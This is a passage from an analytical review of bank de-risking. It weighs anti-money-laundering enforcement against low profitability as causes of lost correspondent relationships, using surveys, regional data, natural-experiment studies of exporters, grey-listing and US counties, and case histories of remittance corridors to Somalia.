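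They estimated how many intermediary countries a payment between any two countries would need, using BIS records of the deposits that banks hold abroad. In at least 14 percent of nearly 46,000 country pairs, banks in the sending country held deposits in the receiving country. Another 74 percent of pairs could connect through one other country, and 6 percent through two. Eight destinations could not receive money this way, and four Pacific islands could not send it either. The records omit deposits between two countries when neither is among the 47 that report to the BIS, so the true network is somewhat better connected.

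A longer chain also means more screening. *Next generation correspondent banking* (Garratt, Koo Wilkens and Shin, 2024) points out that every bank in a chain runs its own sanctions and AML checks, one after another. A payment that now passes through four banks instead of three has one more chance of raising a false alert, and if the last bank stops it, the others have to undo what they have done.

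### What each side told the surveys

In 2015 the World Bank surveyed banks on both sides of correspondent relationships, as well as authorities, about why large banks were withdrawing. According to Nance and colleagues, 24 large international banks, 170 local and regional banks, and authorities in 110 jurisdictions responded. Among the large banks, 95 percent named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason for withdrawing, and 85 percent named poor compliance with AML rules. Only 48 percent of the authorities and 19 percent of the local and regional banks named money laundering concerns. The authorities most often named lack of profit (64 percent) and a changed appetite for risk (55 percent). Local and regional banks also ranked those two reasons, along with reorganisation at the correspondent, above AML concerns.

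Of the three, only the large banks know why they closed the accounts. But they also have reasons to blame the rules. Doing so sounds better than admitting that a poor country's business isn't worth having, and it supports their case for lighter regulation. Nance and colleagues think the complaint worked, and that de-risking did more to put AML reform on the agenda than years of credible criticism that the rules don't catch criminals. Local banks have less to gain from any particular answer, but they may know only the reason given in the closing letter. "Risk appetite" is also a vague reason, since it could refer to a bank's own losses in the financial crisis or to its fear of prosecution after another bank was fined.

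The 95 percent figure also comes from very few banks. It matches 19 banks out of 20, but no whole number out of 24. The large banks' other figures, 85 percent for poor compliance and 80 percent for lack of profit, also fit 20 answers. If 20 banks answered, one different answer would have changed the 95 percent figure by five points.

A later survey suggests that the results depend heavily on wording. In 2019, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a development bank that works mainly in eastern Europe and Central Asia, surveyed 91 respondent banks. Thirty-seven percent said they brought in too little business to justify the cost of due diligence, and 32 percent cited stricter enforcement of AML rules.

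A bank that gives the answer behind the 37 percent figure is blaming both low profit and compliance, though the answer sounds like one about profit. Due diligence on a foreign bank consists largely of the checks that AML rules require, and these are part of the checking cost K in the exit formula.

The share of banks that blamed AML is 32 percent if the due-diligence answer counts as a profit reason. If it counts as a compliance reason, the share is at least 37 percent, and as high as 69 percent if no bank gave both answers.

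The same problem affects a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, which Rice and von Peter describe. About 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, and about 22 percent because of compliance or reputation. About a third said the relationships had become unprofitable, because of either the cost of due diligence or "other economic reasons". This last answer combines the two rival explanations, so the compliance share could be anywhere between 22 and roughly 55 percent, without considering the reasons for the changes in strategy.

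In its 2018 studies of eight countries, the World Bank concluded that correspondents withdrew because of a combination of low profitability and AML concerns. This is probably true, but the World Bank also didn't estimate how much each contributed.

### The case that AML is not the main driver

Nance and colleagues accept that banks have cut ties with whole regions and sectors. They doubt that AML enforcement was the main reason, so they think reforming AML rules to stop de-risking would miss most of the problem.

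Their first argument is that the number of correspondents was already falling in 2011, before the fines that made headlines. They cite the IMF, which traces the retreat to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Afterwards, global banks concentrated on their most important markets, and regulators made them hold more capital and more cash in reserve. This made correspondent banking much less attractive, and would have done so even if the AML rules had not changed.

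They also argue that a bank which makes honest mistakes has little to fear, because the largest penalties went to banks that had broken the law for years or on purpose. They write that "$1 billion fines do not result from a missing suspicious activity report". If bankers believed this, they would put the chance of a ruinous penalty for a well-run correspondent business close to zero, and q × L in the exit formula would hardly matter.

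Finally, many of the largest penalties were for breaking sanctions. Nance and colleagues quote IMF calculations that AML offences accounted for only 16 percent of what banks paid for misconduct of all kinds, and for less than a fifth of the total in the 24 fines above $100 million. Totals for all bank fines are an even worse measure of AML pressure. In Britain, some of the biggest penalties of 2013 and 2014 were for rigging interest rates, JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading losses and failures in currency trading. The United States has no public database that would let anyone separate AML fines from the rest.

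### HSBC and BNP Paribas

Two penalties come up in almost every account of de-risking, and they were for different things.

HSBC's settlement in December 2012 covered both AML and sanctions offences. The bank forfeited $1.256 billion under an agreement that let it avoid a criminal conviction if it reformed, and it paid a further $665 million in civil penalties. American prosecutors found that HSBC's US bank had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate, and that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million. HSBC had also handled payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. According to Nance and colleagues, a Senate investigation showed that the bank understaffed and sidelined its compliance department, rated its foreign affiliates as low risk although the law required the opposite, and failed to review transactions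 that its own systems had flagged.

BNP Paribas's penalty was more than four times as large and was for sanctions offences. In June 2014, the French bank agreed to pay $8.97 billion, nearly all of it forfeiture, and to plead guilty to conspiring to break US sanctions laws. The plea did not include an AML charge. Between 2004 and 2012, the bank had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It left their names out of payment messages and sent Sudanese money through banks in other countries to hide where it came from. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing certain dollar payments for a year.

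Neither bank was unlucky, which supports Nance and colleagues on that point. Their claim that the penalty did HSBC little harm is weaker. They compare the $1.9 billion with the bank's total holdings of $2.7 trillion, of which it was 0.07 percent, but it was also about an eighth of the $15.3 billion profit they give for 2012. The conviction that HSBC avoided could have endangered its right to do business in the United States, and losing that right would have cost far more.

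Both cases also involved payments on behalf of foreign banks. HSBC's US bank was acting as correspondent for its Mexican affiliate, and BNP Paribas used other countries' banks to disguise payments. A director of another bank could reasonably conclude that the next disaster would come from foreign banks' accounts. The misconduct was deliberate, but that would not much reassure a director who wouldn't know if someone in a distant office were doing the same thing.

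### Did banks react before the fines?

Banks can start to worry about a fine long before it is announced, because investigations last for years and the banks involved know about them well before the public does. The Senate published its report on HSBC in July 2012, five months before the settlement. There had been smaller cases too. In 2010, for example, the American bank Wachovia paid $160 million over its lax monitoring of Mexican currency exchanges. Thomas Curry, the former US bank regulator, told Nance in 2018 that several banks had been facing serious enforcement action before 2013, and that the prospect of prosecution was "a major motivation for banks".

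This reply is reasonable but hard to test, because any early closure can be blamed on a fine the bank expected. The speed of the decline is better evidence. In 2012, active correspondents fell by less than 2 percent in every region except Latin America and the Caribbean, where they fell by 4.1 percent. The decline therefore began before the HSBC settlement, but was still small in most of the world. The averages below are calculated from CPMI's yearly figures.

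| Region | Average yearly fall, 2012–14 | 2015–18 | 2019–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.7% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Asia | 2.0% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Eastern Europe | 1.7% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Rest of Europe | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Northern America | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Oceania | 1.8% | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The decline sped up everywhere after 2014, and in four of the seven regions it more than doubled. That timing fits the HSBC and BNP Paribas cases, because a bank that decided to review its foreign accounts after them would have needed a year or two to do it. A cause that was already at work by 2011 can't by itself explain why the decline was so much faster in 2016, which considerably weakens the argument from timing.

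This doesn't prove that the fines were responsible. Banks were also adjusting to the capital and liquidity rules that followed the financial crisis, which took years to come into force. The last column fits neither explanation well. If the fines of 2012 to 2014 had been a single shock, the decline should have faded once banks had finished their reviews. Nance and colleagues thought in 2021 that banks had largely finished adjusting. But the world total fell by another 4 percent in 2022, and the decline in Oceania and Latin America was faster after 2018 than before. Perhaps the decline continued because of the ongoing cost of running the checks.

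### Which countries lost the most

If AML worries contributed to the losses, countries with weak AML controls should have lost a larger share of their correspondents. Rice and von Peter tested this by comparing the percentage each country lost between 2012 and 2018 with its economic growth, trade, corruption, sanctions and AML record.

Countries that FATF had repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than otherwise similar countries. Shorter spells on the list of monitored countries had a weak effect, if any. Offshore financial centres lost 11 points more than others, even after adjusting for population. Perceived corruption was the most robust of the risk measures, and a country that scored 20 points worse on the corruption index lost about 4 percent more. Countries with faster growth in output and trade lost fewer correspondents, as the profit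 explanation predicts.

Countries that had spent longer on the US sanctions list didn't tend to lose more correspondents, and some countries long under sanctions, such as Congo and South Sudan, even gained them. This bears directly on the argument of Nance and colleagues, because if banks had mainly feared sanctions penalties, the countries on the list should have lost the most. Withdrawals followed AML ratings more closely than sanctions, even though the largest fines were for sanctions offences.

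That comparison is hard to interpret, though, because North Korea, Syria and Yemen were on both lists and their economies were also shrinking. The regression therefore has to separate several possible causes of their loss of correspondents. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary, and their sample shrinks whenever they add a variable for which some countries have no data. They also note that banks may group neighbouring countries together. If so, a well-run island could lose correspondents because of its neighbour, and a regression that treats countries as independent would miss this effect.

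Even if the estimates are right, AML ratings explain only part of the decline. Few countries have ever been on FATF's high-risk list, but almost every country lost correspondents. CPMI's figures for 2011 to 2022 show falls of 43 percent in Sweden and 49 percent in Finland, neither of which is generally considered a money-laundering haven. Weak controls help explain why some countries lost more than others, but banks must have had a more general reason for cutting ties with Sweden and Finland, such as cost-cutting or the expense of checking any foreign bank.

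Mergers and new payment systems don't seem to explain why so many banking relationships ended. Rice and von Peter found that most of the big bank mergers happened before 2012, and that belonging to the euro area, where banks can pay each other through a shared system, made no significant difference. Global banks also hadn't opened enough foreign branches of their own to replace their correspondents.

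The regressions also cast some doubt on the idea that fixed costs hit small countries hardest. Once Rice and von Peter allowed for other factors, a country's size mattered little in most versions of the test. Liberia and Djibouti have small economies, yet in CPMI's figures they lost only 7 and 4 percent of their correspondents, against 65 percent in Vanuatu. Unlike them, Vanuatu is an offshore financial centre, but Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands aren't known for offshore banking and they lost more than half. The fixed cost of a check may matter more for an individual bank than for a whole country, since small local banks in the Pacific have had the most trouble keeping their accounts.

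A link between weak controls and lost correspondents also doesn't show that banks went too far. Rice and von Peter consider part of the decline intended, because the rules exist to make banks wary of places where criminals can easily move money. A count of correspondents doesn't measure how much laundering a withdrawal prevented or how many honest customers lost service, and one would need to know both to call the withdrawal excessive.

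### Later work on both sides

Publications since 2021 have mostly restated the two positions. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* describes serving a foreign bank as ultimately a commercial decision, and notes that small countries offer a correspondent few chances to sell other services that would cover its costs. But it also lists large AML penalties and rising compliance costs among the causes.

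Garratt and colleagues give compliance as the main reason. They write that correspondent banks have had to invest in technology, training and reporting systems, and accept the risk of penalties for "inadvertent underreporting of criminal activity". They offer weak support for this explanation. They describe the evidence that banks are leaving some corridors as anecdotal, and they cite a trade magazine article for the claim that banks name compliance risk as their primary reason.

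The word "inadvertent" contradicts Nance and colleagues, who say that the largest penalties punished deliberate conduct. Both could be right. Prosecutors may reserve billion-dollar cases for deliberate offenders, while bankers fear that an honest mistake will later look deliberate, or that an examiner will make them spend millions on new controls even without a fine. The exit formula depends on how likely the banker thinks a penalty is, and none of the surveys asked bankers about that.

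## What natural experiments show about enforcement, grey-listing and lost correspondents

Surveys and payment counts can't separate the effect of AML rules from that of low profits, because both were changing at the same time in almost every country. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, which are events that affected some banks or places but not others that were otherwise similar.

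Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 60 percent of the firms in one town export, and the town's bank then loses its correspondent. Four years later, 50 percent of the firms export. In a second town, whose bank kept its correspondent, the share falls from 58 to 55 percent over the same period. The first town's share fell by 10 points and the second's by 3, so the method attributes the other 7 points to the lost correspondent. The towns can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount if neither bank had lost its correspondent. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two shares were moving in parallel before the loss.

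### What happened to exporters near a bank that lost a correspondent

Exporters receive payments through correspondent banks and may also need them for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once the goods have shipped.

Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, followed exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They used two surveys to find out which of 23 local banks had lost correspondents, and when. They then mapped the banks' branches and counted a firm as affected once any bank with a branch in its village, town or city had lost a correspondent. They paired each affected exporter with an unaffected one from the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. This left 23,751 exporters in 706 places.

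In the year of the loss, the share of affected firms that exported at all fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to unaffected firms. After four years, the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53.2 percent lower after two years. Firms made up some of the lost revenue by selling more at home, but their total sales still fell, and after four years they employed 11.8 percent fewer people than similar unaffected firms. These averages cover all the exporters in a town, including those that used other banks, which suggests firms could not easily switch to a bank that still had its correspondents.

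Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2024) have since revised the paper, and two of them summarised the new results in a column for IPP Media, *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). The paper now mainly compares firms whose own main bank lost a correspondent with firms whose main bank did not. After the loss, a firm's chance of exporting falls by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, when its export revenue is 57 percent lower. The effects are largest for small and young firms and for firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with.

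The earlier town-wide figure of 35.2 points now looks too high, because firms whose own bank loses a correspondent are estimated to become only 19.8 points less likely to export after four years. Those firms should suffer more than the average firm in the same town, and the 2023 version did find a larger immediate effect for them (5.1 points instead of 3.8). But the samples differ, since the company database records main banks mostly for larger firms, which probably cope better.

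*The Review of Financial Studies* has accepted the paper. The abstract of that version, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, gives no numbers but keeps the main conclusions that exports fall significantly, especially at small and medium-sized firms, and that some firms close. The direction of the effect has been the same across the versions, but its estimated size after four years has changed.

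### How strong the evidence on exporters is

The sample contains thousands of firms but only 23 surveyed banks, so trouble at one large bank may hurt every town where it has a branch at the same time, for reasons unrelated to correspondents. To account for this, Borchert and colleagues adjust for the capital, profits and lending growth of the banks in each town. They also find that affected and unaffected towns were similar in many ways, including night-time brightness, a rough measure of local wealth.

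The data start in 2011 and many firms were first affected in 2014, so the researchers had few earlier years in which to check that the two groups were moving in parallel. They find no difference in those years with their main method. With a second method, they find that the affected firms were doing slightly better than the others before the loss, so a small part of the later fall could be a return to normal.

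Falling exports could also cause the loss of correspondents. Correspondents drop banks that send them too few payments, and a bank whose customers are about to export less will soon send fewer. The parallel trends are evidence against this, and so is the 2019 survey of respondent banks, in which only 3 percent named weaker demand from customers as an important reason for the withdrawals.

The percentages for export revenue also need some caution. The researchers calculate them from logarithms, and the average includes firms that stopped exporting. Zero has no logarithm, so the result depends partly on how they count those firms. The fall in the chance of exporting is easier to interpret.

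None of these problems seems large enough to explain away the whole effect. Losing a correspondent very probably does reduce exports.

The study measures how losing a correspondent affects exporters, but it can't show why the correspondent left. Borchert and colleagues attribute the departures to stricter enforcement, mainly because many of them followed the BNP Paribas penalty of June 2014 and because respondent banks blamed compliance. The calculation treats every lost correspondent alike, so the estimates would be the same if all of them had left to save capital. Citing the 35 points as the effect of AML rules therefore assumes that the rules caused the departures, which the study didn't test.

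In a test that involves enforcement more directly, the researchers also compared trade growth in 17 European countries in the 12 months before and after the BNP Paribas penalty. In the countries that lost more correspondents (19 percent on average), export growth fell by 8 percentage points more, and import growth by 24 points more, than in the countries that lost fewer (7 percent on average).

This test is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. They counted correspondents lost from January 2011 to June 2016, so some of the losses came long before the penalty and some came after the period in which they measured trade. The penalty was for breaking sanctions, so even a perfect test would not isolate the effect of AML rules. An effect of 24 points is suspiciously large for a difference of about 12 percentage points in lost correspondents. Other events in 2014, such as the conflict in Ukraine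 and the rise of the dollar, may have affected some of these countries more than others, although the results held when the researchers left out trade with Russia and Ukraine and adjusted for exposure to the dollar.

### What happens when FATF grey-lists a country

A grey-listing is a more direct test of the rules' effect. FATF publishes its list on a known date, and the listing does not require banks to stop any payments. It raises two terms in the exit formula, the checking cost K and the bank's estimate of q, the chance of a penalty, but leaves fee income R unchanged. If banks cared only about ordinary profit, they would have little reason to react.

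Foreign banks do seem to react to grey-listing. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used SWIFT records and found that a country added to the grey list received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number it sent did not change. This is consistent with foreign banks causing the drop, because a listing makes a country's banks look riskier to outsiders but gives those banks no new reason to distrust foreigners.

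They also found that the fall was more likely in payments from countries whose own AML controls were weak, which is harder to explain. The theory would predict the opposite, because a bank that feared prosecution should be most cautious in a country with strict enforcement. Perhaps payments between two weakly supervised countries look doubly suspicious to the New York bank that relays them, or perhaps some of the payments were laundering and the listing stopped them. But payments between countries that were both on the list showed no consistent change, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

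Later studies measured flows of money instead of messages. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows after grey-listing. They used machine learning to choose which country characteristics to adjust for.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, extended this approach at the Inter-American Development Bank. Their data cover 86 countries, including 45 that spent time on the grey list. They estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP around a listing. Outflows changed by smaller and less consistent amounts. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that were more open to trade and foreign capital. When a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent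 of the lost inflow returned.

Countries get onto the list because their controls are weak, and weak controls could drive money away without any list. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also looked for a sudden drop at the date of publication, since a country's institutions don't weaken overnight. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is better evidence that the listing itself matters, but their data are quarterly, so anything else that happened in the same three months could have contributed. Banks also learn of a likely listing during the evaluation, which takes well over a year, and some react early. The drop at publication excludes these early reactions, so the full effect of the process may be larger.

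### Studies that found no effect

Lagarda and Verastegui also review studies that found little or no effect. Kudrle (2009) looked at 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no systematic effect of listing on their share of offshore banking. Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims in 126 countries. Farias and de Almeida (2014) found that stock markets and exchange rates barely moved after FATF's statements.

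Lagarda and Verastegui attribute these results to the data. They argue that if banks withdraw gradually during the evaluation, comparing the year of listing with the year before will show little change. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for them because they did find an effect.

*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) replicated the models behind the positive results. Nance also co-wrote *Heat versus Light*, which expresses doubt that AML enforcement is the main cause of de-risking. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, a later paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance shows that the estimates depend on which countries a researcher includes and what counts as a listing. That isn't surprising, because there are only a few dozen listed countries, some with wars or debt crises of their own.

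Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, appear to contradict Kida and Paetzold. They used differences in when FATF evaluated countries and found that stronger AML policies increased foreign direct investment by 8 percent. Both results could be right, because they concern different events. An evaluation can push any country to improve its controls, which may reassure investors, while the grey list singles out the countries that did badly.

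Lee and colleagues also found that trade between pairs of countries fell by 4 percent, mainly in goods that launderers can use to move money, for example by exaggerating the price on an invoice. The fall was smaller when the two countries' rules became more alike. Evaluations raised the number of detected laundering cases by 37 percent. Some of the lost trade may therefore have been criminal, but the evaluations had no measurable effect on the underlying crimes of fraud, drug trafficking and human trafficking.

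The evidence as a whole suggests that grey-listing modestly reduces the payments and capital a country receives, though the size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, which is fairly secure. A modest effect would also fit Rice and von Peter's finding that short spells on the list had little influence on how many correspondents a country lost.

### What stricter American enforcement did to local banks

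Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, studied banks inside the United States, where no foreign correspondent is involved. They date the tightening of enforcement to late 2012. Regulators stripped First Bank of Delaware of its charter for AML failures that November, and the HSBC settlement followed in December. The researchers cite a consultancy's count that about half of American AML enforcement actions from 2002 to 2011 included a fine, and about 90 percent did from 2012 to 2015.

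The new pressure applied everywhere but mattered more where laundering was more likely. The researchers compared counties that the White House drug policy office had designated as drug trafficking centres with other counties from 2010 to 2016. In 2012, the designated counties had 53 percent of the country's bank branches but produced 74 percent of its suspicious activity reports.

Small banks reduced their branches and deposits in the drug-trafficking counties, while large banks expanded there. The total number of branches did not fall relative to other counties, and total deposits rose. Large banks made 14 percent more loans to small firms under a federal law that encourages lending in poorer areas, which roughly offset the decline at small banks. The number of small businesses rose, as did house prices.

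The evidence supports the prediction that exits rise with penalties, but only for small banks. The likely reason is the fixed cost of compliance. The researchers quote a 2018 industry estimate that AML work cost small banks 0.83 percent of their assets and large banks 0.08 percent. At that rate, a small bank with $200 million in assets would spend about $1.7 million a year. Large banks took on more of the risk, perhaps because they could spread the cost, or because they thought prosecutors would hesitate to seek convictions against them.

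The designated counties were larger and richer than the others, so large banks might have expanded there anyway as the economy recovered. But large banks' share of branches followed a similar path in both groups of counties from 2006 to 2012 and diverged only afterwards. The results were broadly the same when the researchers compared neighbouring counties or left out the strongest housing markets.

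The study's main limitation as evidence on de-risking is that it counts branches, deposits and loans but not closed accounts, so it could miss people who lost their accounts in counties that kept their branches. A money transfer operator whose small bank left the area might not be accepted by the large bank that replaced it. The expansion was in standardised lending, such as government-backed loans and mortgages, and the customers most exposed to de-risking may need neither. Ağca and colleagues note that, according to the US Government Accountability Office, many banks blamed fines and stricter enforcement for their cutbacks along the Mexican border.

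Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that an AML policy in Colombia reduced bank deposits in areas with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then lent less in other parts of the country. Small firms that borrowed from these banks lost sales and invested less, although nobody suspected the firms of laundering. The harm came from a shortage of loans and did not require any bank to drop them as customers.

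Enforcement also seems to affect prices. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, compared the cost of cross-border payments around the world. Laundering risk raised the cost more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This fits the exit formula, in which a risk costs the bank money only if somebody might punish the bank for it, although a comparison between countries is not a natural experiment.

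### Did the payments disappear or take another route?

The studies give some evidence that de-risking moved some payments to other banks and stopped others. The harm from a move would be mostly delay and higher fees, but when payments stopped, families and firms lost the money itself.

Sanctions provide the clearest case of re-routing. In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) found that sanctioned banks often kept their access to the payment system, but through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries. Where sanctions expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks lost links to Western banks too, and turned to alternatives such as the Chinese yuan. Those banks lost links because of where they were, which is de-risking by country. This complicates Rice and von Peter's finding, from data ending in 2018, that countries under sanctions for longer did not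 lose more correspondents.

By contrast, Collin and colleagues found that countries received fewer payments in total after they were grey-listed. Re-routing payments through a third country should not change that total. If a German bank stops paying a bank in a listed country directly and sends the money through Turkey, the listed country still receives one payment message, now from Turkey. Some payments must therefore have stopped, moved outside SWIFT or become part of larger, less frequent transfers.

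They found only limited evidence of any effect on trade, which suggests that much of the business continued and people found another way to pay. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their own data also miss money that shifts to money transfer operators, informal networks or cryptocurrencies. Recorded inflows therefore fall by more than the money that actually arrives, and some of the unrecorded money moves through channels that the authorities can monitor less well.

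The exporters in Borchert and colleagues' study lost business. Their exports fell, and sales that had only moved to another payment route would still have appeared in their accounts as exports. Other firms in the same country might have taken over the foreign customers, reducing the national loss, but tests for this within industries gave mixed results. As more of their industry lost access, exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export, perhaps because some foreign buyers moved their whole order to another country. However, the export revenue of firms in unaffected towns rose slightly.

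Launderers can re-route their money too. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, studied what happened after Caribbean offshore centres tightened their rules. Business activity rose in the American counties with financial links to those centres, especially among small firms, in industries prone to laundering and in areas with heavy drug trafficking. They conclude that criminals set up front companies in the United States because the offshore route had become harder to use.

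This casts doubt on the explanation given by Ağca and colleagues, who also found more small businesses in drug-trafficking areas but attribute them to better lending. They looked for signs of front companies and found that cash-heavy businesses, the most useful kind for laundering, did not drive the growth. The two studies examine different rules and counties, so both explanations may hold. But without a check for front companies, a rise in the number of small firms is not evidence that a local economy is healthier.

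### Could a study isolate the effect of monitoring software?

No published study seems to have done so. Lagarda and Verastegui come closest, arguing that many banks keep official country-risk ratings inside automated compliance systems and update them only when FATF publishes its list. On that day, the software might start to require extra documents or raise alerts at lower amounts for every customer connected with a newly listed country. This would explain a sudden drop in inflows at publication, even though banks had known for months that a listing was likely.

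But these studies measure payment flows, not the screening systems, so they can't establish whether automated screening caused the drop. The same drop would occur if a compliance officer read FATF's statement and called the payments department, or if a committee had agreed in advance to withdraw once the listing was official.

In the United States, screening software may instead have helped large banks serve customers whom small banks could no longer afford to check. Ağca and colleagues cite an industry survey in which small banks used less AML technology than large ones, and it was the large banks that expanded in risky counties. But large banks differ from small ones in so many other ways that the study can't test this explanation.

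To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need banks that faced the same rule change but used different screening systems. For example, some correspondent banks might load the grey list into their software automatically, while others have staff review each country by hand. When FATF lists a country, researchers could compare how many respondent banks each group drops in that country and in others. The figures below are invented.

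| Correspondent banks | Respondent banks' country | Closures per 100 accounts, year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic update | Newly listed | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Automatic update | Not listed | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Review by hand | Newly listed | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Review by hand | Not listed | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Closures rose by 1 per 100 everywhere, for reasons unrelated to the list. The listing added another 4 per 100 at the automated banks and 2 per 100 at the others. If the two groups of banks were otherwise alike, half of the closures the listing added at the automated banks would be due to automation, and the other half would have happened without automation.

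Banks that automate screening probably differ in other ways from banks that don't, because a bank that fears penalties may be more likely to automate. A better experiment would use a change that the banks did not choose, such as a software supplier altering a country's default risk score for all its clients on the same day. Banks that used another supplier would serve as the comparison.

Either study would need dated copies of each bank's country scores and alert thresholds, the alerts themselves, and a record of what staff decided about each one. It would also need what each account earned the bank and cost to check, to separate closures for compliance reasons from closures for low profit, and payment records from other banks, to show whether customers who lost an account found another route. Researchers outside the banks can't get most of this, partly because suspicious activity reports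 are secret. Supervisors have the access, and FinCEN obtained much of this data from TD Bank.

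## What happened in remittance corridors that lost their banks

When a bank closes a money transfer operator's account, the effects on the operator's customers rarely appear in national statistics but are easier to see in histories of particular corridors. The corridor to Somalia is the best documented. The Caribbean and the Pacific islands have also lost many banking relationships. People kept sending money to all three places, but it is much less clear whether they paid more or sent less than they otherwise would have.

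### Barclays leaves the remittance business

Somalia had no formal banking sector in 2013, so Somalis abroad relied on money transfer operators to send money home. Oxfam estimated that they sent about $1.3 billion a year, more than all humanitarian aid to the country.

In the spring of 2013, Barclays told more than 140 British remittance firms that it would close their accounts within 60 days. According to Mondaq (2014), the bank had decided to reduce its exposure to such firms, particularly those sending money to Somalia, after an internal review in late 2012 and early 2013. City AM's *Somali transfer firm wins right to keep banking with Barclays* reports that the bank publicly cited "the well-known risks of money-laundering and terrorist financing". In court, its representatives said that recent large fines, and the bad publicity a failure might bring, had prompted the review. HSBC's settlement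 came in December 2012, around the time of the review.

The Center for Global Development reports that Barclays closed only the accounts of operators with less than £10 million in net tangible assets (roughly, physical and financial assets minus debts). That spared large companies such as Western Union and MoneyGram. The threshold does not measure how good an operator's controls against money laundering are. It therefore fits the prediction that banks drop customers more for their category than for their conduct. It also fits the explanation that banks drop customers who bring them little profit, because small firms usually bring a bank less business.

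Barclays would have struggled to judge each firm individually because the British tax authority, HMRC, supervised operators' AML controls but did not tell banks which operators had complied well. Its position was like that of the bank in the earlier example, which drops ten operators because it can't tell which one is dangerous.

The closures also affected people outside Britain, because many European operators sent their Somali payments through London. A British trade association estimated that Barclays' decision affected up to 90 percent of the market, though others have questioned the figure.

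### Dahabshiil v Barclays

Dahabshiil, one of the largest remittance firms serving Africa, had around 100,000 customers in Britain when Barclays gave notice in May 2013 that it would close the firm's account. Dahabshiil sued under competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. It argued that banking for remittance firms was a separate market, that Barclays dominated it, and that closing the account would be an abuse. It asked the High Court to keep the account open until a trial.

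On 5 November 2013, Mr Justice Henderson granted Dahabshiil an interim injunction to keep its Barclays account open. He did not have to decide at this stage who was right. According to *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013), a notice from the barristers at Brick Court Chambers announcing the win, he found a serious case to answer on whether the market was as narrow as Dahabshiil said and whether Barclays dominated it. He also found that a later award of money would not make up for losing the account, and that the balance of harm clearly favoured keeping it open.

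A dominant company may refuse a customer if it has an objective justification and the refusal is proportionate. Barclays argued that reducing its exposure to risky firms was such a justification, and the judge left this question, the most important one for de-risking, to be decided at trial. According to the law firm Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013), the court thought it unclear whether the defence would succeed. The two companies settled in 2014, so no judge ruled on it. By that autumn, Barclays had left the remittance sector completely.

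Competition law is poorly suited to keeping remittance firms' accounts open. When HSBC dropped many of these firms in 2012, Barclays was still serving them, so HSBC's customers would have found it harder to argue that it dominated the market. As more banks leave, those that remain become easier to sue for closing accounts, so a bank that expects others to leave has a reason to go first.

### The American closures

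The remittance corridor from the United States to Somalia lost its banks one after another. Sunrise Community Banks, its largest provider, closed all its accounts in 2011 to comply better with rules on terrorist financing. Bell State Bank in North Dakota closed several money transmitters' accounts in early 2014, citing federal restrictions and possible fines. In early 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed its remaining money transmitters' accounts after the regulator of national banks issued it a cease-and-desist order. The Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, estimated that about $250 million in support from the United States was at risk.

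The Merchants Bank closures are the clearest example of enforcement leading to an exit, because the regulator acted against the same bank that then dropped the operators. But an order of this kind requires a bank to correct its failings, so Merchants could in principle have paid for better controls and kept the customers. In the exit formula, the order raised both the checking cost K and the chance of a penalty q, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

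Each bank's departure also made the next more likely. Remittance operators that lost one bank applied to those that remained, which then held a larger share of a business that regulators were watching closely.

The US Government Accountability Office interviewed 12 American money transmitters serving Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal for its report *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018). All 12 had lost some banking relationships in the previous ten years, but money kept reaching all four countries. Nine of the transmitters had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers.

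### The safer corridor that never opened

In late 2014, the British government feared that remittances from Britain to Somalia might collapse. Its aid ministry, DFID, worked with the World Bank on an emergency route called the Safer Corridor Pilot. Edward Paice, director of the Africa Research Institute, wrote that DFID intended to have it designed and running within 12 months.

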